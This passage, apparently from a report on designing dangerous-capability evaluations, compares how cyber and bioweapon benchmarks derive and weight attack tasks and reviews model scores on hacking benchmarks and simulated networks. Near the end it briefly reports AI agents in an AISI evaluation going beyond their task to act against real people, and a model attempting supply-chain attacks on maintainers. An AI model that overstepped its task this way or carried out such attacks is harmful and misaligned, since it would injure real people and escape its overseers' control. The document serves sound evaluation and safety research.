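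Two outside reviewers matched all 18 activities to their definitions, so the categories are at least recognisable. But a different clustering method produced only partly similar groups, and other researchers could reasonably have produced a different list. None of the 18 activities is specific to attacks. A penetration test would probably fall under inspection, which also includes safety reviews and compliance checks. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the other three fields may be more useful than this one.

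### Weights from the labour market

GDPval uses GDP to choose sectors and total wages to choose occupations. Wang and colleagues compare benchmarks with employment and earnings in each line of work. To weight an activity, they multiply each occupation's employment by O*NET's rating of the activity's importance in that occupation, then add up the results. Hua and colleagues do not weight their activities. They report how many task statements fall under each one, from 1,732 for analysis to 30 for rule enforcement, but those numbers depend on how finely O*NET divides the work.

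Even for measuring AI progress, researchers disagree about using the labour market in this way. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to base a general benchmark on GDP shares or O*NET. They expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few industries, and chose 11 domains on that basis. Their list includes cybersecurity and biology but leaves out government and real estate, both of which are in GDPval. The best model scored 12% when they released the benchmark in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers.

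Both benchmarks are meant to measure valuable work, but GDPval measures value by wages and GDPx by expected revenue, so cybersecurity is absent from GDPval's occupations and is one of 11 domains in GDPx. Neither wages nor expected revenue measures how much harm a task could do. Registered nurses have the second-highest total earnings of the occupations in GDPval, $323 billion a year, because there are so many of them. A step in an attack that only a few hundred people in the world can do would get almost no weight in a benchmark that matched the labour market perfectly, yet a model that made this step easy could be very dangerous.

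## Listing the tasks of an attack when no occupation performs it

Job analysts can watch, interview and survey the people who do a job. Nobody can do that with attackers, and very few people have ever attempted a biological attack. The occupational databases describe lawful work, so they can supply only some of an attack's tasks.

Two papers offer substitutes for job analysis. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses records of what attackers had done. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues at the research firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, 2025) relies on experts' judgments of what an attack with bacteria would involve.

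### Attack chains and MITRE ATT&CK

Security specialists already had two ways to break a cyberattack into parts. One is the attack chain, which models an attack as a sequence of phases. The version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven:

1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the tools.
3. Delivery: getting the tools to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a weakness to get in.
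5. Installation: securing lasting access.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came for, such as stealing data.

The other is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways to reach them. The security company SCYTHE counts 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the Enterprise part of version 19, from April 2026. The techniques are about as detailed as a task inventory, while the seven phases are closer to O*NET's broad activities, so a test could include all seven phases and still miss most of the techniques.

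MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as based on real-world observations. According to the security company F5 (2021), these come from public reports and from security teams and researchers who analyse attacks. The catalogue therefore contains what defenders have noticed and chosen to share.

MITRE revises the catalogue regularly. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April reports that version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A test of whether a model can hide from security software, but not of whether it can disable that software, would have covered the old tactic. It now covers only one of the two new ones, which makes the gap visible. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists both new techniques that involve AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The catalogue is therefore updated to include uses of AI, but only after an attacker has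 tried them and someone has noticed.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that attack chains and ATT&CK both organise past behaviour. This makes them more suitable for an investigator studying a break-in than for an evaluator, who has to judge a model before its release and think about people who haven't acted yet.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

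Rodriguez and colleagues want to choose a basket of typical cyberattacks and track how much AI reduces the time, money or skill needed for each phase, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce what an attacker needs for phases that used to require a lot of time, money or skill.

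To fill the basket, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The records cover the use of Gemini, Google's AI model, by known state-linked hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Many entries are requests for help with a single task, such as research on a target, rather than attacks. They also used a database of major cyber incidents and the detailed breach investigations of Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns.

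They selected seven attack types that were common, could do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing (deceiving people with messages), malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic), intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through undisclosed software flaws.

The seven types overlap. Phishing is a way in, malware is a tool and an undisclosed flaw is a weakness, so a single attack can involve all three. Counting how many of the seven a test covers would therefore mean little, for much the same reason that counting task statements of very different sizes can mislead.

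### Finding the costly phases

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the phases that are hardest for attackers. They drew up a first list from Mandiant's records, then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks since 2010.

Each expert estimated the working days and expenses for every phase of two attacks. They had to assume that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. Seven attacks got two independent estimates and six got one, and the experts then commented on one another's figures. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

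| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

These averages depend heavily on which attacks are in the sample. Without the 2020 SolarWinds breach, the average cost of the last phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share from 17.6% to 11%.

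The shares can serve as weights, like the percentages in an exam blueprint. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, an average attack would cost about 18% less, whereas halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%.

The time an expert needs for a phase is a questionable measure of how much that phase holds attackers back. If a phase takes a Google expert two days out of a hundred, it doesn't count as a bottleneck, even if most criminals could never get through it. Weighting a job's tasks by working time has the same flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues also asked for the least time a sophisticated attacker would need, but such an attacker is even less like a novice.

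### Fifty challenges

To test a model on the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. The challenges came from the private library of Pattern Labs, the firm where Gekker and colleagues work. They had never been public, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

The paper reports success rates for four groups of skills. If each challenge belongs to one group, the rates fit only one split of the 50:

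| Skill group | Challenges (inferred) | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 16 | 6.25% |
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 15 | 40% |
| Developing malware | 10 | 30% |
| Gathering information | 9 | 11.11% |

The mix of challenges matches the cost estimates fairly well. Information gathering makes up 18% of the challenges, and reconnaissance makes up 19% of the cost. Malware and exploitation together make up 52% of the challenges, compared with 46% of the cost for weaponization and exploitation. The last phase has no group of its own, although challenges that simulate a whole network may include some of it.

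Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. The model is far out of date, so the choice of challenges is now more relevant than the score.

That choice depended on what Pattern Labs had already built. Phishing is one of the seven attack types, but the paper's list of representative techniques covered by the challenges does not include deceiving people. A puzzle with a hidden string tests deception poorly, because success at deception depends on how a person reacts. The military researchers had similar trouble with tasks that were hard to stage.

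### What recorded incidents leave out

Google DeepMind's framework uses records of incidents in place of the survey that a job analyst would send to workers. These records have the clear advantage of showing what attackers did. Workers may exaggerate the demands of their job in a survey, but an attacker whose requests ended up in Google's records had no such motive.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows how representative the sample is. The nursing exam's owner could check this by contacting nurses who hadn't replied to its survey, but nobody has a list of attackers to contact.

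Undetected attacks are the most obvious gap, and they can distort the weights given to tasks as well as the list of tasks. Suppose attackers use two techniques 1,000 times each, and defenders notice 80% of the uses of one and 10% of the uses of the other. The records will show 800 uses of the first and 100 of the second, so the first will seem eight times as common. Collecting more incidents in the same way won't correct this. The technique defenders rarely notice may also be the more dangerous one.

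Zhang notes that breach investigations usually begin at the point where the attacker got in, because earlier work may leave few traces or none. That earlier work includes reconnaissance and weaponization, the two phases that were most often bottlenecks in the expert estimates. Breach records are therefore likely to contain the least information about the phases an evaluator most needs to understand.

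Gemini's usage records partly make up for this, because attackers may ask an AI model for help while they are still preparing. But the records cover only one company's model and groups that Google had already identified, so they don't include, for example, an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

Attacks that AI makes newly possible are also missing, because they haven't happened yet. The records show what attackers tried with the models of the time, so they wouldn't reveal that a later model could do something no attacker had thought worth trying. Rodriguez and colleagues try to look ahead by favouring attack types that seem likely to benefit from AI. However, they judge this partly from past misuse and existing evaluations, so a surprising new ability could escape both the records and the selection. They plan to keep updating the basket, which should shorten the delay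 before new attacks are included but can't remove it.

The 13 attacks used for the cost estimates have another bias, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose them for their exceptional impact. Critical incident studies collect failures as well as successes. Researchers might learn more about what stops an ordinary attacker from a set of abandoned or botched attacks than from another famous breach.

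### A task list for bacterial attacks

Biology has far fewer incidents to learn from. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for AI agents, recommends that designers base their threat models on past bioterrorist attempts and on what new technology may allow. Past attempts can suggest tasks, but they are too few to show how common or important each task is. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework therefore relies mainly on expert judgement.

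Ackerman and colleagues limited the first version to bacteria. They drafted an outline of an attack from the literature and their own experience, then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the White House science office and the University of Maryland School of Medicine. The resulting outline has 9 categories divided into 27 elements. It covers decisions and planning as well as laboratory work, because Ackerman and colleagues thought existing benchmarks neglected the parts of an attack that aren't strictly biological.

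They call this outline a schema rather than a chain because "chain" would wrongly suggest a fixed sequence. The experts' comments had made it clear that an attacker might go back to earlier steps or take a different route.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks within each element. They aimed for as complete a list as possible, but started with the elements they knew best and the tasks they considered most important. After Ackerman and colleagues had merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained. The experts classified each one in several ways:

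- Necessity: essential to success, or helpful but not required.
- Context: whether the task applies to every attack or only to certain bacteria, objectives or routes.
- Type: technical, operational or a mixture.
- AI's potential to help with it, from "None" to "Extensive".

This is close to the first half of a job analysis, in which analysts prepare a draft from documents, list tasks with experts, and then have the tasks rated. Recording the context improves on a simple vote because a task that is essential on only one route can stay on the list with a note about where it applies.

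The survey of people who do the work is the step of job analysis that has no equivalent for an attack. Task lists that come only from a panel tend to be narrow, and here nobody outside the panel could fill the gaps. The panel itself would not meet O*NET's standard, which requires experience in the occupation.

The experts also left out some tasks on purpose. Ackerman and colleagues wanted tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years, and told the experts to omit any that were common to many kinds of terrorism rather than specific to biological weapons. The Navy made a similar cut when it removed tasks such as standing for inspection from its test for radio operators. The Navy's cut was safer, because it could assume that sailors can stand for inspection, whereas an attacker may not be able to manage the general parts of a plot. A model that helped only with those parts could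 do well on another security test and show nothing unusual on this one.

### From 117 tasks to 1,010 prompts

To turn the list of tasks into a test, seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training, mostly of graduate student level, wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. Every task had at least three writers, including at least one expert, and tasks where AI might help extensively had five.

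They produced 2,991 queries. Ackerman and colleagues removed those that were unclear, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general. They also merged duplicates and set aside some that were too specific, which left 1,361.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned the queries into prompts, the exact wording to put to a model. They collected over 7,000 candidates from people writing prompts online, from red teaming and from existing benchmarks. After removing duplicates and checking quality, they kept 1,010 that could reveal uplift, meaning that someone with ordinary search tools could not easily answer them.

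That last filter suits the purpose, since a model that repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. But because of it, the prompts no longer represent the task list. Even an essential task could disappear if the answers to all its questions are easy to find. A score on the 1,010 prompts therefore measures how a model does on the parts of an attack where answers are hard to find by searching, not what share of the attack it could help with.

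Operational security, which concerns how attackers avoid discovery, has 13 of the 117 tasks (11%) and 95 of the 1,361 queries (7%). *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the finished prompts, and its percentages imply that only about 29 of some 1,228 scored answers (2%) came from this category. Part of the drop in share comes from the trial's design, which used some prompts twice with different bacteria. The rest probably comes from removing general questions and questions that a search could answer.

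In the trial, 15 experts rated a model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user was to accept them. A formula combined these ratings into a risk score. The formula does not include the earlier judgements about necessity, so a good answer about an optional task counts as much as an equally good one about an essential task. In practice, a category's influence on the overall result depends on how many of its prompts passed the filters.

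### An admission, and a list that few people can see

Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the panel or research team had developed, planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to rely on "proxy knowledge of past cases and deductive reasoning." They chose panelists who had assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases, and they argue that such experts probably have a broader view of biological weapons than most attackers do. They also concede that attackers may have stronger motives to find an unusual route, and they recommend combining the benchmark with red teaming.

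The argument about breadth is plausible for the main routes, which past programmes and academic studies describe. It is weaker for the small practical obstacles that people discover only by attempting the work. Experts with laboratory experience will know some of these from lawful research, but nobody on the panel could say from experience which ones stop an attacker.

Ackerman and colleagues restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a step-by-step guide. They also withheld the details of four of the nine categories, but they offer the full schema on request to people with an established record in AI safety.

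This decision seems sensible, but it weakens one of their claims. They present it as a strength that other researchers can see and criticise how the framework divides up an attack. Now only people they approve can do this for the task list. Everyone else can check the procedure and the counts but not whether an important task is missing, which is the main question about content validity.

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) call the framework an important step but "primarily task-centric". They object that it has no scale for how far an answer moves from general information towards practical help, and that it doesn't describe misuse as a process with stages.

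The nine categories run from the decision to seek a weapon to its use, so the objection about stages is only partly fair. But the trial scored answers one at a time. A model could answer well on many separate tasks and still be unable to connect them, or it could help with every step of one route and still have a modest average score. *ABC-Bench* recommends that a benchmark's tasks match the steps of a single pathway, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing all of it. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework includes some of the information needed for this analysis, because it records which tasks depend on a particular route, but the trial reported results only by category and by the reason for including each prompt.

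The objection about practical help is harder to assess. The trial did rate the completeness of each answer, from vague to detailed enough to carry out the task, which comes close to what Provatas and colleagues want. They were also introducing their own alternative, a matrix in the style of ATT&CK with 10 tactics and 22 techniques. It classifies the ways AI systems could assist misuse and deliberately omits the steps of making a weapon, so it could not replace the missing task list. MITRE has published guidance for building catalogues like ATT&CK in other fields, but MITRE had thousands of observed attacks to organise, far more than exist in biology.

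### How the two approaches compare

| | Google DeepMind | Biothreat Benchmark Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Recorded AI misuse, incident databases and breach investigations | Literature and ten experts |
| Level of detail | Seven attack types, with bottlenecks by phase | 9 categories, 27 elements, 117 tasks |
| Weighting | Expert estimates of each phase's cost | Experts rated necessity, but the score doesn't use it |
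| Attackers' skill | Costs for a median Google expert; four levels of challenge difficulty | Experts and non-experts wrote the queries |
| Public | Attack types, average costs, techniques covered | Procedure, counts, outline of five categories |
| Not public | Incident records and challenges | Full task list and details of four categories |

Google DeepMind has better evidence that attackers do the things on its list, but the biothreat framework breaks an attack into tasks more completely. Someone with access to the framework could see which tasks have few prompts or none. Such gaps are harder to find in Google DeepMind's paper because it goes from broad attack types to selected bottlenecks without listing all the tasks in between. It gives bottlenecks for six of the seven attack types and none for cross-site scripting, one of the two kinds of attack on web applications.

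Neither team fully uses the weights it describes. Rodriguez and colleagues include weights for how common each technique is as part of their benchmark, but the paper doesn't report them. They also propose a score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks, yet their main results are the percentages of challenges the model solved. A reader can't convert these percentages into cost reductions, because solving a challenge of a given difficulty doesn't show how many days of an attacker's work it would replace.

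Both teams wanted to account for attackers of different skill but made little progress. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that AI could let more people launch sophisticated attacks and could make attacks faster and larger. Their records of AI misuse come from state-linked groups and their cost estimates from experts, so the evidence is more relevant to the speed and scale of attacks than to whether newcomers could launch them. The difficulty levels help a little, since "easy" challenges are those that a practitioner with limited experience could solve.

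Ackerman and colleagues argue that low-skilled attackers deserve particular attention because they are more likely to attempt a biological attack and have more to gain from AI. Having non-experts write questions was a good way to represent these attackers, since an expert might not think to ask what a beginner needs to know. But the trial's reported results don't separate prompts that would help a beginner from those that would help a state laboratory. One point on its safety scale covers answers that would be harmful in the hands of "experts or rank amateurs".

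Zhang found the same vagueness in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, and at least three describe no attacker. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before a test begins: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A lone graduate researcher with a university laboratory and a small criminal group with rented computers might both count as "moderately capable", but the researcher would mostly need help with planning and the group would mostly need knowledge. The importance of each task on a list should therefore be rated separately for each kind of attacker, which neither team did.

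These task lists also differ in how much outsiders can check. Anyone can look for omissions in Google DeepMind's list of techniques by comparing it with ATT&CK, since both are public, but people outside Google can't check how analysts sorted the 12,000 records. The challenges would lose much of their value if Pattern Labs published them. The biothreat framework has no public catalogue to compare with, so an independent check would need a second group of vetted experts, ideally one that writes its own list before seeing the first.

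An outside reader can find some errors from a study's published tables alone, but would need the task list to notice a missing step. Ackerman and colleagues report that 47.6% of answers in their trial were either a safety concern or both accurate and complete, by the stricter of two standards. The same measure ranges from 75.9% to 94.4% across categories, but the overall figure can't be lower than the figure for every category. The overall figure is probably the correct one, because only 42.3% of answers met the standard for completeness and 17.8% raised a safety concern.

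## How much of real attack work cyber benchmarks cover

Evaluators can use an attack chain to check which phases of an attack a benchmark tests. They also need to check what each task requires the model to do, because a model may answer questions about a phase correctly without being able to carry it out.

### Four kinds of cyber benchmark

The simplest benchmarks are sets of questions, such as CyberCertBench's exam questions and CyberMetric's set of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions can cover any phase of an attack, but the model doesn't carry out any of those phases.

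Capture-the-flag challenges are the most common way to test language models' attack skills, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Many focus on one weakness in one machine. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, object that such challenges have a "presumption of guilt", because the model knows that its target has a flaw. Real attackers first have to find out which machines are worth attacking, and the challenges leave out much of that reconnaissance.

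Other benchmarks use known vulnerabilities, which are publicly recorded flaws in real software. They differ in how much information they give the model. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CyberGym gives the model a whole software project without the location of the flaw.

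Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, contain several machines. The model has to explore the network, break into one machine and use it to reach others, until it achieves a goal such as stealing data.

| Kind of benchmark | Examples | Phases the model usually has to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | CyberMetric, SecEval | None |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Cybench, NYU CTF Bench | Mainly exploitation, with some weaponization |
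| Known vulnerabilities | CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench | Weaponization and exploitation |
| Simulated networks | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | Most phases from reconnaissance onwards, though often without people to deceive or defenders to avoid |

These are typical designs, and there are exceptions. The challenges that Google DeepMind used, for example, include a group on avoiding detection and blame.

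### Gaps that researchers asserted

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that cyber evaluations focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a machine. They name eight projects that use capture-the-flag challenges and note that one of them, CyberSecEval 3, covers a broader but still limited range of attack phases. They didn't count benchmarks or tasks by phase, so their review doesn't show whether exploitation accounts for half of all tasks or nearly all of them.

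Their own test has a milder form of the same imbalance. Of their 32 representative techniques, eight fall under exploitation, three under installation, and four or five under each of the other phases. Yet in their cost estimates, exploitation was a bottleneck less often than weaponization or reconnaissance.

They also write that models show significant potential in the neglected phases, but their results are mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at avoiding detection and blame but poorly at gathering information. They suggest that the challenges on avoiding detection and blame may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. A higher score in one phase doesn't show that a model is more dangerous there unless the challenges in each phase are about equally hard for an attacker.

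*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim. Its table lists 11 widely used security benchmarks: four for generating attacks, two for capture-the-flag challenges, two for detecting vulnerabilities, one for triggering them and two for repairing them. The paper says these benchmarks miss critical steps such as exploit chaining (using several weaknesses one after another) and command and control. But the table doesn't assign the benchmarks to phases, and the paper doesn't explain how the missing steps were identified.

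This claim would be too strong if it were about all cyber tests. PACEbench, which came out four months earlier, has five challenges in which the model must use one compromised machine to reach the next. Rodriguez and colleagues list four techniques under command and control. The claim may still hold for the 11 benchmarks in the table. Zhuo and colleagues are arguing for new benchmarks and for AI agents that can attack, so they had a reason to emphasise what existing tests lack.

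Measuring the gap would require labelling each task in a set of benchmarks with the attack phases it involves, much as Wang and colleagues labelled tasks with O*NET activities. Neither paper includes such labels. The claim that exploitation dominates is plausible because it fits the tasks in most of these benchmarks, but it isn't enough to work out how much of an attack remains untested.

### Gaps that researchers measured

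*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between what models know about security and what they can do. It combines existing benchmarks with new ones in five categories: knowledge questions, capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which each side attacks the other while defending its own systems, simulated networks, and the handling of personal data. The best models scored about 70% on knowledge but 20–40% in the contests, which require many steps against an active opponent. They scored 22% on challenges involving robots.

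Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing but can't do the same in a contest. Nobody has shown that a score of 70% is equally hard to reach on both tests. The lower contest scores also partly reflect the software around the models, since better matching of model and software improved contest results by up to 2.6 times.

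Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a knowledge score as a measure of attack ability. CAIBench is also large but unbalanced, with about 14,500 questions across its three knowledge tests and 117 challenges across its four capture-the-flag sets. An average over all of these items would depend almost entirely on the knowledge questions. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues wanted to measure skills that matter in security jobs, but they acknowledge that they can't yet guarantee their tests do so.

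Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested how many of 118 known flaws models could find in five web applications built for the purpose. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 4–8% of them, or 10–19% with professional testing tools. The paper calls the share of flaws found "coverage", which is different from the share of attack work that the test includes. The test leaves out attacks on networks and the deception of people. Dahiya and colleagues also develop specialised security models and present the low scores as an argument for such models.

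### Agents and professionals on a real network

Giving models real work and comparing the results is a more direct way to find out what benchmarks miss. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professional testers each received $2,000 and agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. Several AI agents, including the new ARTEMIS, did the same job. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models and checks their findings before submitting them.

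Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding on how hard it was to find and exploit and on its severity, which was worth 1 to 8 points. The table compares the highest-scoring tester with three of the agents.

| Participant | Valid findings | Total score | Place out of 15 | Score on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | 1 | Not tested |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 | 2 | Not tested |
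| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 | 48.6% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 | 45.9% |

The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them. Individually, they had between three and 13 valid findings, and the better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten. Dahiya and colleagues misreport these results when they cite the study as showing that AI agents found only nine vulnerabilities where human testers found 49.

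The study's abstract also makes it easy to underestimate the best agent's cost. It mentions the agent's second place and then a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

The comparison between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is the most informative for content validity. Running the same model, GPT-5, they scored almost the same on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, but on the real network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going in a large, complicated environment, but doesn't add security knowledge. Short puzzles hardly test these abilities. The exact ratio means little, though, because each agent had only one attempt at the network and the gap in valid findings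 (six against four) was smaller than the gap in scores.

The agents' mistakes also depended on the interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with such interfaces, missed that flaw and reported minor problems instead. But it used the command line to find a flaw that no human found, on an older server that the testers' browsers refused to load. Many benchmarks give models only a command line, so they could miss both the weakness with graphical interfaces and any later improvement.

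Lin and colleagues then picked four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each vulnerability at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them. If so, a benchmark that shows the model where the flaw is would skip the step that held this agent back.

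Even this study left out some attack work. Its rules prohibited phishing and destructive actions, and everyone began with a student account. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore provide little evidence about deceiving people or avoiding defenders, both of which could be essential in a real attack.

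### Testing whole sequences

Some newer tests are designed to include what isolated tasks leave out. PACEbench does this in stages, with 17 challenges that have one vulnerable machine, seven in which the model must look for vulnerable machines among several, five in which it must move from one machine to another, and three with a firewall. The seven models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 had some success with single machines and much less with several, and none got past a firewall.

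Liu and colleagues weight the four groups at 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, a bit like an exam blueprint. But their published formula adds up successes within each group instead of averaging them. If they calculated the score that way, the 17 single-machine challenges, which are the easiest group, could contribute 3.4 of a possible 7.6 points, or about 45%, more than twice their stated weight.

*CyScenarioBench* describes a test from Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber capabilities. Irregular studies real incidents, maps the attackers' options as a tree of possible steps, and builds new simulated organisations in which a model has to choose a route. Some tasks test a single skill, others a branch of the tree, and the largest a whole attack with several possible routes. Some scenarios include meeting recordings and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, both of which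 hidden-flag puzzles usually lack.

This improves coverage in a way that a list of phases doesn't show, because a model could do well at each phase separately and still fail to use what it learned in one phase during the next. Irregular expects the test to reveal such failures, including dead ends and losing track of what has changed. But simulated employees may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and Irregular acknowledges that its environments can't fully reproduce real defences and human behaviour. It keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them, which also prevents outsiders from checking what the scenarios leave out.

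The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of simulated networks. One of the earlier networks, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to the news story *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of that model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and an industrial network called Cooling Tower in three of ten.

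AISI then made its networks harder, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no route planted by its designers. This partly answers the objection about a presumption of guilt, since the designers didn't know in advance how a model would get in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

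GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the model's fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

Twelve successes are strong evidence about this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of winning 12 runs in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than 78%. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are a sample of one for any claim about company networks in general. Repeating the test also can't correct a problem that all the runs share. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching for the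 model.

Tests without a security team cover less of an attacker's work, because hiding is a real task only when someone is looking. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* proposes simulated networks in which one AI system attacks and another defends. The company, which is also behind CAIBench, argues that tests without a defender underestimate real-world risk. For many attacks, such tests could instead overestimate it, because a defender might catch a model that would otherwise succeed.

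Realistic tests can also be dangerous. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its work after it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor runs in real time. Tests with less internet access are safer, but they may cover less reconnaissance, since much information about a target is online.

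### Scores in late 2026

Several tests of isolated skills no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested a range of models on Cybench's 39 challenges, with three runs per challenge. GPT-5.5, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model, solved 94.1%. Its only failures were the seven runs, out of 117, that it refused.

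Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on three private sets of tests: CyScenarioBench, a set of separate tasks, and FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | What it requires | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's separate tasks | One well-defined skill at a time | Not reported here | 20 of 22 solved at least once |
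| CyScenarioBench | A whole attack sequence | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | Finding unknown flaws | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | Finding unknown flaws | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | Finding unknown flaws | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | Finding unknown flaws | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | Taking over a simulated company network | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |

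GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy and CyScenarioBench differ a lot, although both require a long series of steps. Solving one difficult network every time doesn't mean a model can solve any scenario it gets. On FrontierCyber, both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't match what is difficult for these models. A developer could therefore be wrong to treat failure on medium tasks as evidence that a model can't do hard ones.

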